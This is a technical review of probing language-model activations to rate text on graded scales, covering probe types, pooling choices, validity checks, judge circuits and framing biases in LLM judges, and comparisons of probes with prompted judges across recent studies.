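$$P(y_i = 1) = \sigma(w \cdot h_i + b), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}.$$

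*Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026), which trains probes to recognise grammatical sentences, finds the weights by minimising

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \big[ y_i \log p_i + (1 - y_i)\log(1 - p_i) \big] + \alpha \lVert w \rVert^2,$$

where $p_i$ is the predicted probability that $y_i$ is 1, and $\alpha$ plays the same role as $\lambda$.

Ordered labels fall between these cases. Ridge regression treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 3 to 4, while a cumulative-link model, the subject of *Cumulative link models for deep ordinal classification* (2019), learns where each grade begins and ends:

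$$P(y_i \le k) = \sigma(\tau_k - w \cdot h_i), \qquad \tau_1 < \tau_2 < \dots < \tau_{K-1}.$$

All $K$ grades share a single set of weights, and the thresholds $\tau_k$ cut the resulting line into $K$ parts, which can have different widths. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) includes a probe of this general kind, alongside linear and logistic probes, for predicting the proficiency levels of language learners' essays.

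The ordinal probit model is closely related but replaces $\sigma$ with the cumulative normal distribution. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) uses it for repeated ratings and notes that it helps when data are scarce, because all the grades share one line and seeing a 5 also makes a 4 more likely. Tayebi Arasteh instead used a logistic model with separate weights for each grade. This model ignores the order of the grades during training, but its expected grade gives a single score.

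### An example with two activations

Suppose a model has only two activations per text, and a cumulative-link probe for grades 1 to 4 has learned the weights $w = (2, 1)$ and the thresholds −3, −1 and 3. For a text with activations (0, 2), the weighted sum is 2 × 0 + 1 × 2 = 2. The probability of a grade of 3 or lower is σ(3 − 2) = 0.73, and the probability of 2 or lower is σ(−1 − 2) = 0.05, so the probability of exactly 3 is about 0.68. The table gives the results for this text (C) and three others.

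| Text | Activations | Weighted sum | P(1) | P(2) | P(3) | P(4) | Expected grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (−2, 2) | −2 | 0.27 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.01 | 2.0 |
| B | (1, −2) | 0 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.68 | 0.05 | 2.7 |
| C | (0, 2) | 2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.68 | 0.27 | 3.2 |
| D | (2, −2) | 2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.68 | 0.27 | 3.2 |

Texts C and D have quite different activations but get identical predictions, because the probe measures position along only one direction. The weighted sum rises by 2 from A to B and again from B to C, but the most likely grade changes only once, from 2 to 3. Grade 3 covers the range from −1 to 3, which is twice as long as grade 2's range from −3 to −1.

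### Why good and bad labels don't give an even scale

Texts that clearly have or clearly lack a property are often easier to collect than graded texts. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026), which measures environmental, social and governance content, describes the common practice of training a classifier on such texts and treating its prediction as the strength of the concept. This may rank texts sensibly, but the distances between their scores can be meaningless.

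Logistic regression only has to put each text on the correct side, with some confidence. A good text with a weighted sum of 3 (counting the constant) has a predicted probability of 95%, and moving it to 6 raises this to 99.8%, which barely reduces the loss. If the training set labels both 4s and 5s as good, the labels don't require a 5 to score higher than a 4. The probe may also rely on a cue that separates the two groups but doesn't increase with the grade. For example, the presence of a swear word might separate toxic sentences from harmless ones without showing how toxic they are.

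The weighted sum is evenly spaced in the special case where the share of raters who call a text good follows a logistic curve as the property increases. But if the labels are so clear-cut that a probe can separate the groups perfectly, the size of the weights depends on the strength of the penalty, so the units are arbitrary. A researcher who needs real grades can use a small set of graded texts to fit thresholds along the probe's direction, which corrects the spacing but doesn't help if the probe ranks the texts in the wrong order.

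### A question in the prompt

Researchers can take activations from the text alone or from a prompt that also asks about the property. Tillman and Mossing compared the two on four yes-or-no tasks: harassment, violence, false answers to factual questions, and the sentiment of film reviews. In the prompted version, an instruction followed the passage, for example to answer whether it contained violence. The probe used the activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the model would answer.

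The question improved the probes, most of all when there were few training examples. A likely reason is that a model processes text from left to right, so the last token of a bare passage mainly has to help predict the next word. After a question about violence, the model has to gather what it has computed about violence into the last position. Left-to-right processing also means that a question after the passage can't change the activations inside the passage, so the model has to process the passage only once and each additional question takes little extra compute. Also mentioning the category before the passage helped only slightly more.

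The best evidence for ordered scales comes from images. *Latent Ordinal Evidence, Misaligned Outputs* (2026) trained linear probes on models that process both images and text. On the dataset where a neutral prompt worked worst, the probes' predictions had a Spearman correlation of 0.26 to 0.37 with the true labels, depending on the model. A prompt that described the scale and the answer format raised it to about 0.76. The gain may be smaller for text, or for properties that a neutral prompt already brings out.

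A prompted probe is harder to interpret, though, because the activations just before the answer probably contain much of the model's own verdict. The probe may partly be correcting that verdict instead of measuring the text independently. Tillman and Mossing's results fit this: combining the probe's output with the model's yes-or-no answer hardly improved on the better of the two alone. A prompted probe may also inherit the model's sensitivity to wording.

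### Last token, average or attention

A probe for whole texts needs a rule for reducing the tokens' vectors to one. Last-token pooling keeps only the final vector. Mean pooling averages all of them, which can dilute a brief signal: one insult in a 400-token comment contributes only 1/400 of the average. Attention pooling learns which tokens matter. With a learned vector $q$, the weight of token $t$ and the pooled vector are

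$$a_t = \frac{e^{q \cdot h_t}}{\sum_s e^{q \cdot h_s}}, \qquad \bar h = \sum_t a_t h_t.$$

If $q$ is zero, all the weights are equal and the result is the mean. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tested a version that has several sets of weights ("heads") and also learns to favour tokens near the start or end. On one collection of datasets, including news topics and bank customers' questions, mean pooling generally beat last-token pooling, and eight-head attention mostly beat both. On a second collection, last-token pooling generally beat mean pooling, and attention had no clear advantage over last-token pooling. Attention pooling is therefore reasonable when it isn't clear which tokens carry the signal, but it has more parameters to learn.

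*PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026) compared 19 pooling rules on 17 concepts and three models. Averaged over all concepts, good rules differed little. The best, a hierarchical rule based on windows of tokens, had an AUROC of 0.780, compared with 0.764 for the last token. This average understates the difference considerably because six of the concepts were very easy. On concepts of medium difficulty, such as toxicity and frustration, the best rule was ahead by 0.04 to 0.11. The method for finding the concept's direction mattered more than the pooling rule, as two common methods differed by 0.15.

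Tillman and Mossing, by contrast, found that averaging over the passage did much worse than using the last token. The results may differ partly because Agarwal cut most texts to a fixed range of lengths and asked no question, so the last token was not a natural place for a summary. Averaging seems safer for texts presented without a question, while the last token is the better default after a question. Both studies used yes-or-no labels, so neither shows which method gives the most accurate grades.

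Training can also determine which layers and tokens a probe reads. The probes in *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (Meyoyan and Del Corro, 2026) summarise the tokens within each layer, then combine these summaries across layers. They were competitive with much larger specialised models on safety and sentiment classification. The largest probe has up to 35 million weights, though, so it could learn much more on its own than a linear probe can.

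### Checks on what a probe has learned

To measure how much accuracy luck can produce, researchers can shuffle the training labels, repeat the whole procedure and test on the true labels. *What are They Thinking?* (2026) does this, and also replaces the activations with random ones. If the best of 40 layers reaches an AUROC of 0.56 with shuffled labels, then 0.58 with real ones means very little. But shuffling can't rule out that the probe relies on surface cues, because it also breaks the link between those cues and the labels.

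A control task tests whether a probe is too powerful. In the version Hewitt and Liang proposed in 2019, every word gets a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising them, so a good probe should do well on the real task and badly on the control. *What are They Thinking?* addresses the same problem by compressing the activations to fewer dimensions, which gives the probe fewer weights. If accuracy hardly drops, the information probably comes from the activations rather than the probe's flexibility.

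Surface cues need their own tests, such as measuring how well a cue predicts the labels without any activations. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) does this for length and uses the result to indicate which datasets a probe is likely to help on. Tayebi Arasteh ran similar checks on wording and found that the probes' signal was largely lexical and didn't transfer to other medical topics or grading systems. A probe could do quite well on this data by recognising the source, since almost all the claims with very low evidence came from one database and most of those with high evidence came from a list of overturned medical practices.

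Another test is to remove the cue, as Agarwal did for seven of the 17 concepts in PoolBench, including hedging and causation. For these, Agarwal made the negative examples by rewriting the positive ones without the telltale words, keeping the lengths within 25 tokens of each other. For the other ten, the negative examples came from different sources. Probes scored above 0.90 on six concepts, all from the group with different sources, and near chance on five, all from the rewritten group. This suggests that part of the high accuracy comes from differences in topic or source, but doesn't prove it, because some concepts are harder than others. Agarwal tried to limit the effect of these differences by drawing the examples for each concept from at least three domains.

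### A decodable label may play no part in the model's output

A probe that passes these checks shows only that the label can be recovered from the activations, and the model may never use that information. Activations preserve a lot about the wording of a text, so a probe can often extract properties that have no effect on what the model does next.

Tayebi Arasteh's probes had a median AUROC of 0.72 for the strength of evidence, but the grades that the same models gave when asked were no better than chance. In PoolBench, Agarwal took directions that detected a concept well and added them to the model's activations to make it write text with more of that concept. This usually had little effect. For most concepts, the share of words expressing the concept changed by no more than 0.05. To find out whether a model uses some information, researchers have to change the activations and see whether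 the output changes.

### From an evaluation to an answer

Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) ran such experiments in *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* to explain why a judge's verdict can depend on the answer format. For instance, Gemma-3-12B rated the similarity of two matching descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake as 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar. The researchers argue that a shared set of components in the middle to late layers evaluates the text, and that separate components near the end convert that evaluation into a rating or a word.

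One study tested five open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters on five tasks: judging whether a sentence is grammatical, whether one sentence follows from another, how similar two sentences are, how helpful a chatbot's answer is, and how positive a Yelp review is. For each task, the researchers paired texts with opposite labels, such as a five-star and a one-star review. They ran the model on one text, replaced the values on selected internal connections with those from the other text, and measured how far the expected rating moved towards the other text's rating.

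In 21 of the 25 combinations of model and task, at most 200 connections were enough to move the rating nearly all the way. The exceptions were Gemma-3-12B on helpfulness and Yelp reviews, and Llama-3.1-8B on Yelp reviews and on whether one sentence follows from another. Gemma-3-12B has about 1.46 million candidate connections on the grammar task, and randomly chosen connections had almost no effect.

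Feldhus and colleagues compared the rating and yes-or-no versions of the grammar task to find which components they share. They analysed 17 of Gemma-3-12B's attention heads, the parallel units that move information between tokens. Three heads contributed to both versions, nine only to ratings and five only to yes-or-no answers.

The researchers switched off the shared components to check that they are specific to judging, and the judgments collapsed. In four of the five models, switching them off harmed factual knowledge less than switching off an equal number of random components, with one exception among the 20 comparisons. But judging and factual knowledge are far from completely separate. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on clinical questions still fell from 78% to 48%. Gemma-3-12B's fell from 79% to 18%, much further than with random components, so the same components seem to serve both judging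 and knowledge in that model.

The most direct test of whether different prompt formats share an evaluation was to swap activations between them. The researchers took the shared components' activations from a prompt that should get a rating of 5 and inserted them into a yes-or-no or similar prompt with a negative answer. The table shows how often the answer became positive.

| Model | Grammar | Follows from | Similarity | Yelp | Helpfulness |
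|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100%* | 99% | 100% | 66% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25%* | 4% | – | 0% | 22%* |
| Gemma-3-12B | 15% | 4% | 50% | 0% | 8%* |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 92%* | 4% | 5% | 31% | 41% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0% | 1% | 97% | 1% | 5%* |

\* 26 or fewer pairs

This is strong evidence for Qwen2.5-7B and weak evidence for the rest. Feldhus and colleagues attribute the failures to the final components. On the "follows from" task, for example, the probability is split among three possible answers, and none may be clearly the most likely. They acknowledge that the failures could also occur because the evaluation itself takes a different form in the two formats.

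Steering worked more consistently. The researchers averaged the difference between the activations for high-rated and low-rated texts on one task, then added twice this average to the model's activations while it rated texts on another task. Adding the direction from the grammar task raised Qwen2.5-7B's average rating on the "follows from" task from 2.75 to 4.94 out of 5, and Gemma-3-12B's from 3.27 to 4.21. The other three models ended above 4.9. Random directions of the same size lowered Gemma-3-12B's average rating in all 20 control runs.

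One direction can therefore move ratings on different tasks, but ordinary ratings may depend on more than that direction, since a push strong enough to give nearly every text a 5 overrides the text. Steering failed across formats. A direction from yes-or-no similarity prompts changed the average similarity rating by between −0.8 and +0.4 points, depending on the model. The researchers see this as support for separate final components, but it fits at least as well with an evaluation that isn't fully shared between formats.

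A probe trained on a layer before the final translation may read a more usable evaluation than the model's answer provides. Feldhus and colleagues also used a single learned direction as a grader, and on most tests its scores tracked human labels nearly as well as a supervised probe's did.

### How surface cues enter the activations

A probe on a judge's activations could pick up the judge's biases along with its evaluation. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for such biases inside the model. They collected answers to 4,500 questions and reframed them without changing their content, for example by adding a note that 87% of reviewers found the answer unhelpful. Seven judges scored the answers from 1 to 10.

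Unfavourable framing lowered every judge's average score, by between 0.36 points (GPT-4.1) and 0.94 points (Qwen3-14B). Favourable framing changed scores much less. With Llama-3.1-8B, the note about unhappy reviewers lowered an answer's score by 1.56 points on average, but a note that 92% of reviewers found the answer helpful also lowered it slightly. Among the favourable cues, only a claim that the answer had been carefully revised clearly raised scores.

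In three open models, Xu and colleagues then compared the activations at the last token with and without each cue. Each type of cue shifted the activations along its own set of about three to five directions, which became more distinct in later layers. Adding a cue's main direction to the activations for an unaltered answer lowered the answer's score, and subtracting it when the answer contained the cue brought the score back close to the original. Random directions of the same size had less than a tenth of the effect. Using a different cue's direction had an effect two to two and a half times weaker than using the matching cue's direction, but still much stronger than using a random one, so the biases partly overlap.

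These results have limited scope because the researchers estimated the directions only from answers whose scores had moved by at least two points. Many cues left the score unchanged.

Those unchanged scores illustrate that activations can contain information the model doesn't use in grading. A classifier could detect unfavourable framing from the activations with an AUROC of about 0.97, even when the framing didn't affect the score. Predicting whether the score would drop by at least one point was harder. A linear classifier on the bias directions reached 0.82 on three benchmarks absent from its training data, compared with 0.63 for a language model given only the text. The activations can therefore help to flag unreliable scores.

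Since the cues are so easy to decode, a probe trained on human labels will probably use them whenever they correlate with those labels. The components responsible can also be hard to find. *Opening LLM Judges* intervened on 41 judges and found that attribution methods, which estimate each component's importance, don't reliably identify the pathways that carry surface biases.

### Combining the scores from every layer

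LAGER, a method that Lai, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, introduced, lies between a prompted judge and a probe. The judge gets an ordinary prompt for a score from 1 to 9. Normally, the model computes the numbers for its output tokens, called logits, only from the last layer's vector. LAGER repeats this calculation with the vector after every layer and keeps only the logits for the nine score tokens. If $z_\ell(s)$ is the logit for score $s$ at layer $\ell$, the method computes

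$$z(s) = \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} w_\ell\, z_\ell(s), \qquad P(s) = \frac{e^{z(s)}}{\sum_k e^{z(k)}}.$$

The judge's grade is then the expected score under these probabilities. In the untuned version, all the layers have equal weight. In the tuned version, the researchers fit the weights to a small set of human scores once per model and use them for every task. A model with 32 layers needs 33 weights, one for each layer and one for the input to the first layer, while a linear probe needs thousands. Unlike a probe, LAGER can't find a new direction in the activations, because it uses the model's own directions for the score tokens.

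The last layer often doesn't give the best scores. In Mistral-7B and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, scores from roughly layers 20 to 30 agreed most with human ratings, the last layer did worse, and the lowest layers were of little use. The table shows the Spearman correlation with human ratings on a 1-to-5 scale for three sets of chatbot answers, averaged over prompts with and without reasoning.

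| Judge | Modal score | Expected score | LAGER, equal weights | LAGER, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| InternLM3-8B | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The tuned version beat the expected score for all six judges, by 0.01 to 0.08. For four of them, equal weights did almost as well, so most of their gain came from using more layers rather than from the human labels. For InternLM3-8B, equal weights did worse than the expected score, so the gain depended on tuning.

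Llama-3.3-70B was the only judge whose expected scores did worse than its modal scores, and it had one of the largest gains from LAGER. In Licht and colleagues' tests, this model's expected scores stayed bunched near the ends of the scale. Earlier layers may put less probability on a single score, so including them would spread the probabilities out again. Lai and colleagues found a related improvement with Llama-3.1-8B on one dataset, where the mean squared error, with all scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1, fell from 0.092 with expected scores to 0.060 with LAGER.

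The expected score still matters when the layers are combined. For InternLM3-8B on the same dataset, the correlation was 0.55 with the full method, 0.52 with the expected score from the last layer alone, and only 0.37 with the most probable score from the combined layers. LAGER also did better when the judge gave a score directly than when it reasoned first. Lai and colleagues report that the method also raised the correlation with human ratings of emotional intensity by up to 0.09.

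## Does a probe rate text on a scale better than the prompted model?

Whether a probe does better depends mostly on how well the prompted model turns its own evaluation into a number. A probe can do much better than the model's own scores when those are poor, but it ties or loses when they are already good. Nearly all the evidence comes from comparing a probe on an open model with prompting the same model. The comparison isn't quite even, because the probe learns from labelled items, sometimes thousands of them, while the prompted model usually sees none.

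### Sentence similarity and star ratings

Feldhus and colleagues took three scores from a single prompt, which contained the text and a question, such as how similar two sentences are on a scale of 1 to 5. The prompt did not describe the levels or include scored examples. At the last token before the answer, the researchers recorded the modal score, the expected score and the activations at one layer. They got the third score from a ridge regression probe trained on the activations. They used five-fold cross-validation, splitting the texts into five parts and predicting the labels in each part with a probe trained on the other four.

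The table shows the Spearman correlation with the labels on two datasets, with at most 500 texts each. The STS-B labels are people's ratings of how similar two sentences are, and the Yelp labels are the star ratings that reviewers gave.

| Model | STS-B, modal | STS-B, expected | STS-B, probe | Yelp, modal | Yelp, expected | Yelp, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.845 | 0.869 | 0.872 | 0.883 | 0.904 | 0.867 |
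| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.707 | 0.768 | 0.887 | 0.904 | 0.915 | 0.896 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.826 | 0.869 | 0.881 | 0.901 | 0.914 | 0.882 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.884 | 0.908 | 0.902 | 0.881 | 0.915 | 0.872 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.800 | 0.844 | 0.893 | 0.907 | 0.915 | 0.899 |

On sentence similarity, the probe beats the expected score for four of the five models. Only two of the margins are large, 0.119 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.049 for Gemma-3-27B. The other two, 0.003 and 0.012, could easily be due to chance with so few texts. On Yelp reviews, the expected score beats the probe for all five models, by 0.016 to 0.043, and the modal score also beats it for all five.

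On sentence similarity, the five probes' correlations fall between 0.87 and 0.90, while those of the expected scores range from 0.77 to 0.91. This suggests that the activations of all five models contain about the same amount of usable information about similarity, and that the models differ mainly in how well their scores express it. On Yelp, every model's expected scores reach at least 0.90, which leaves the probe little room to improve on them. A probe also has to estimate thousands of weights from a few hundred texts, and errors in those estimates lower its accuracy somewhat on any dataset, with no gain on Yelp to offset the loss.

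Feldhus and colleagues attribute the Yelp result to the match between the scale in the prompt and the stars in the labels. The models and the labels probably also agree on what makes one review more positive than another, because Spearman correlation depends only on the order of the scores, so matching units can't be the whole explanation. Star ratings often appear next to reviews online, so the models have probably seen many of them. Similarity ratings are much rarer, and the people who rated STS-B followed written descriptions of the levels that the prompt left out. Without those descriptions, it isn't obvious whether two sentences about different dogs on a beach should get a 2 or a 3. A probe can learn the rating convention from the labels, and a prompted model might learn it from a better prompt, but the experiment didn't include one.

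### Is the gain from the activations or from the labels?

The same experiment offers a rough way to separate the two. The researchers also graded text with a single learned direction from one attention head, which they trained to reproduce the model's own ratings, without human labels. Its average correlation on sentence similarity was 0.84, compared with 0.85 for the expected score and 0.89 for the probe. On Yelp it averaged 0.84, well below the expected score's 0.91. It beat the expected score in only one of the ten cases, Llama-3.1-8B on similarity.

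Reading the activations without human labels therefore gave no general advantage, which suggests that much of the probe's gain comes from the labels. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the probe had access to a whole layer, while the direction used only one dimension of one head.

A few labels could also improve the judge, but it would match the probe only if the labels changed how it ranks the texts, for example by being included in the prompt as scored examples. Correcting only how harsh or spread out its scores are wouldn't be enough.

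### RewardBench and a wrong count

On a third dataset, 200 chatbot answers from RewardBench, the probe did worse than the expected score for four of the five models. The average correlation was 0.37 for the probe and 0.40 for the expected score. According to the paper, the probe overfitted (learned accidental features of its training texts) because it had about 4,000 activations per text but only about 40 training examples per fold.

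The paper's count of training examples doesn't fit its method. With 200 answers and five folds, each probe trains on 160 answers and is tested on the other 40, so the paper appears to give the size of the test set instead. Overfitting is still a reasonable explanation, since 160 examples are few for 4,000 weights, but the shortage of training data was much less severe than the paper suggests.

The result also has little to do with scales. The paper lists RewardBench among its datasets with continuous ratings, but the labels only mark each answer as chosen or rejected. If there are equally many of both, the Spearman correlation of a grader without ties is

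$$\rho = \sqrt{3}\,(\text{AUROC} - 0.5),$$

so even a perfect grader reaches only 0.87. The averages of 0.40 and 0.37 correspond to an AUROC of about 0.73 for the expected score and 0.72 for the probe.

### Probes trained on good and bad answers

Girrbach and colleagues tested probes on chatbot answers rated from 1 to 5, but trained them on yes-or-no labels. One set of probes learned to distinguish preferred answers from rejected ones. Another learned to distinguish strong models' answers from weak models' answers, which requires no human ratings. They took the judge's activations on a prompt that asked it to evaluate the answer.

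The probes and expected scores were about equally accurate at giving the better of two answers the higher score. Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, averaged 80% accuracy with expected scores and 79% to 80% with the probes. On single ratings, the probes did worse than expected scores. The table shows Phi-4's Pearson correlations with seven sets of ratings, using the probe trained on strong and weak models. For the "yes" column, the researchers asked the model whether the answer was good and used the probability of "yes" as the score.

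| Ratings | Number | Expected score | Probability of "yes" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiGGen Bench, by people | 2,780 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| BiGGen Bench, by GPT-4 | 68,805 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| UltraFeedback | 60,917 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| FLASK, by people | 2,001 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| FLASK, by GPT-4 | 2,001 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| MT-Bench | 320 | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| Vicuna | 320 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
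| Average | | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.47 |

The other probe, trained on preferred and rejected answers, averaged 0.46.

Girrbach and colleagues suggest that training on yes-or-no labels pushes the probe's scores towards the two extremes, which lowers a Pearson correlation even if the order of the answers is right. This effect could be large enough to explain the average gap in the table. If the scores and the ratings both follow a bell curve, replacing every score with one of two values, depending on whether it is above or below the median, reduces the Pearson correlation to $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 80%, of its original value. For Phi-4, the correlation would fall from 0.59 to 0.47, a drop equal to the average gap.

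The individual rows don't support this explanation. The same probe matches the expected score on BiGGen Bench and UltraFeedback, where extreme scores should hurt it too. The researchers found that the probability of "yes" was usually close to 0 or 1, yet it still beat the probe on all four sets of ratings where the probe fell behind. The paper also defines the probe's score as the weighted sum before the sigmoid function is applied, and that sum has no upper or lower limit.

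A more likely explanation is that the probe learned something other than the quality that some of the raters had in mind. Features that distinguish a strong model's answers from a weak model's, such as style, may predict quality well on one dataset and poorly on another. A ranking test in the same paper is consistent with this. GPT-5 mini ranked 22 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and the expected scores from Phi-4 had an average Spearman correlation of 0.42 with its rankings. The probe's correlation was 0.43 when its training data came from the same collection of prompts and preferences, but 0.33 when it was trained on answers from strong and weak models. Rank correlation doesn't depend on how extreme the scores are, so the training data also affected how well the probe ordered the answers.

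Training the same probe on ratings from 1 to 5 would settle the question, but the paper doesn't include that experiment. Its results are weak evidence against using probes to rate text on a scale in general, and better evidence that labelling answers as good or bad is an unreliable substitute for graded ratings.

### Models with poor score probabilities

For Qwen3 14B, the probe's average correlation with the single ratings was 0.48, compared with 0.29 for the expected score. Girrbach and colleagues conclude that probes can recover information when a model's output probabilities are badly calibrated. But when Qwen3 14B wrote some feedback and then a score from 1 to 10, the written scores had a correlation of 0.53, which is higher than the probe's.

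The tokeniser may be a simpler reason for the poor expected scores. Qwen models split the number 10 into the tokens "1" and "0", so if the calculation uses only the first token, it counts a 10 as a 1. This fits the pattern across models, as expected scores had lower correlations than written ones for all three Qwen models but about the same correlations for Phi-4 and Llama-3.3-70B. Expected scores were also good for the Qwen2.5 models that Feldhus and colleagues tested on a scale of 1 to 5, where every score is a single token. It's worth checking how the tokeniser splits the scores before training a probe to improve on a judge.

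The case for a probe is clearer with Prometheus-v2 7B. Its developers trained it to write feedback followed by a score, and it failed to follow a prompt that asked for only a number, so it had no usable expected scores. The probes averaged 0.39 and 0.40 on the single ratings, slightly above the 0.36 for its written scores. On the GPT-5 mini rankings, they raised the correlation from 0.25 to between 0.36 and 0.38. But Phi-4's ordinary scores were far better on the single ratings, so a researcher free to choose the model would gain more by switching to Phi-4 than by adding a probe to Prometheus.

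### A null result on two rubric benchmarks

*Opening LLM Judges* reports no benefit from probes when judges score one answer at a time against a rubric. *Opening LLM Judges* used two benchmarks with human ratings of text in Indian languages, Samiksha and Pariksha, and tested 50 judges on the first and 44 on the second. Each test had only 80 rated items. These are the average Spearman correlations with the human ratings:

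| Benchmark | Judge's own score | Best single layer | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samiksha | −0.006 | −0.005 | +0.017 |
| Pariksha | +0.013 | +0.003 | −0.053 |

The researchers had predicted that probes wouldn't help. They argue that probes mainly correct for surface cues that mislead a judge when it compares two answers, and that a single answer involves no comparison for such cues to affect. Their length check, the surface-confound score, is based on the same idea.

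The null result is a poor test of that prediction because the judges' scores had no relation to the human ratings either. If neither method works, the experiment can't show which is better when a judge does work. The human ratings may have been too noisy, or the judges may have been weak in these languages. The experiment also had only 80 items, and with that few, two unrelated sets of scores typically have a correlation of about 0.11 in either direction by chance. Adding judges doesn't remove this uncertainty, since they all scored the same items. The probes had fewer than 80 items to learn from.

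In the LAGER experiments, where the judges' scores did correlate with human ratings, using earlier layers improved pointwise scores. The verbosity ratings described earlier show that length can also influence a judge that sees only one answer. It's therefore too early to rule out probes for rubric scoring.

### Small models that imitate a large one

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report the largest gains on text in *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, using an approach they call "Representation-as-a-Judge". They had Llama-3-8B answer questions from GSM8K (school mathematics), MATH (competition mathematics) and GPQA (graduate-level science). DeepSeek-V3 then rated each solution from 1 to 5 on five qualities: consistency with the problem, logic, informativeness, fluency and factual accuracy. The researchers kept the same number of solutions at each score and trained small classifiers to predict the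 scores from the activations of four models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters.

The table shows F1 averaged over the 15 combinations of dataset and quality. A perfect set of predictions would get 100%, and random guessing would get about 20%.

| Model | Prompted | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 18% | 52% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 13% | 49% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 18% | 53% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23% | 51% |

The probes did far better than the prompted models, but three of the prompted models did no better than guessing. The researchers also sampled the models' answers at a temperature of 0.6, which adds noise, and didn't test expected scores. The study therefore shows that a probe can get much better ratings from a model that is nearly useless as a prompted judge, but it provides little evidence about whether a probe would improve on a model that already judges well.

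One solution in the paper shows how a small model can fail when prompted to grade. The problem asks for the total length, in inches, of the ladders that two workers climbed, and the solution is correct. DeepSeek-V3 gave it a 5 on all five qualities, and the probe on Qwen3-1.7B predicted four 5s and one 4. When prompted, Qwen3-1.7B gave scores of 2 to 4 and criticized the solution for converting each worker's total to inches before adding them. A single example can't show how often the model makes this kind of mistake. Li and colleagues infer that evaluating an answer takes less capacity than writing a good evaluation of it, which fits the table, where the probe on the smallest model did as well as the one on the largest.

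Labels alone weren't enough, since Qwen3-0.6B averaged only about 20% when fine-tuned on the same scores. With so few examples, a small classifier on fixed activations was apparently much easier to train than the whole model, though better fine-tuning might have narrowed the gap.

The results have other limits as a test of scales. When a solution should get a 5, F1 scores a prediction of 4 no better than a prediction of 1. The labels come from DeepSeek-V3, so a probe that matched them perfectly would also copy that model's mistakes. Keeping equal numbers of solutions at every score left test sets of only 17 to 142 solutions. On the smallest, for fluency on GSM8K, one solution changes accuracy by about 6 percentage points.

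The researchers also trained the Qwen3-1.7B probe on one of the two mathematics datasets and tested it on the other, and its F1 fell to between 10% and 28%. New probes trained on AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended requests, scored 57% to 65% when grading fluency but only 23% to 29% when grading factual accuracy, not much better than guessing.

### Graded labels for images

*Latent Ordinal Evidence, Misaligned Outputs* uses much larger test sets and newer models, but all four of its tasks use images. The labels are the age group of a face, the severity of diabetic eye disease, the decade of a photograph and the aesthetic quality of a picture. The paper compares linear probes with a minimal prompt and with a detailed prompt that describes the scale and guides the model from a rough category to an exact level. The table shows the share of exactly correct answers, averaged over four models, including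 Qwen3-VL and Gemma-4.

| Task | Levels | Detailed prompt | Probe | Probe-based correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age group | 8 | 64% | 76% | 79% |
| Eye disease | 5 | 82% | 89% | 92% |
| Decade | 5 | 35% | 68% | 72% |
| Aesthetic quality | 5 | 40% | 67% | 70% |

The gap of 16 to 77 percentage points that the paper emphasises is between probes and the model's own answers to the minimal prompt. Averaged over all tasks and models, accuracy was 35% with the minimal prompt, 55% with the detailed prompt and 75% with the probe, so the detailed prompt closed half of the average gap.

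The remaining 20-point difference is still substantial. On aesthetic quality, the task most like rating a text, the probe's average error was 0.36 levels, compared with 0.81 for the detailed prompt. The eye disease result is less impressive because 73% of the images show no disease, so a grader that always answers "none" would be right 73% of the time. The probes also had far more labels than those in the text studies, from about 1,000 images for the decades task to 28,000 for eye disease. Some of their advantage may come from learning how common each level is and where one level ends and the next begins.

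The researchers argue that the output layer filters out information about the scale. They measured how much of their probe's direction in the activations lies in the subspace that the output layer uses to score the number tokens, and found about 1%. That is several times higher than chance, since a random direction in a space of 4,000 dimensions would share just 0.1% to 0.2% with the subspace for five to eight number tokens. Even a small component can decide the answer if it is consistent. The accuracy gap is better evidence that the models' answers leave information unused.

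The last column in the table is for a method that combines the two graders. Small trained modules convert the activations from six layers into a probability $P(c)$ for each score $c$. The method then adjusts the model's own logit $L(c)$ for that score:

$$L'(c) = L(c) - \lambda\,\omega\,\big(Q(c) - P(c)\big).$$

Here $Q(c)$ is the model's own probability for the score, $\omega$ is the highest of the probabilities $P$, and $\lambda$ is a strength the researchers choose on validation data. If the model gives a 3 a probability of 0.6 but the modules give it 0.2, the logit for 3 goes down. The logit goes up for any score to which the model gives a lower probability than the modules do. A confident reading of the activations has more effect than an uncertain one.

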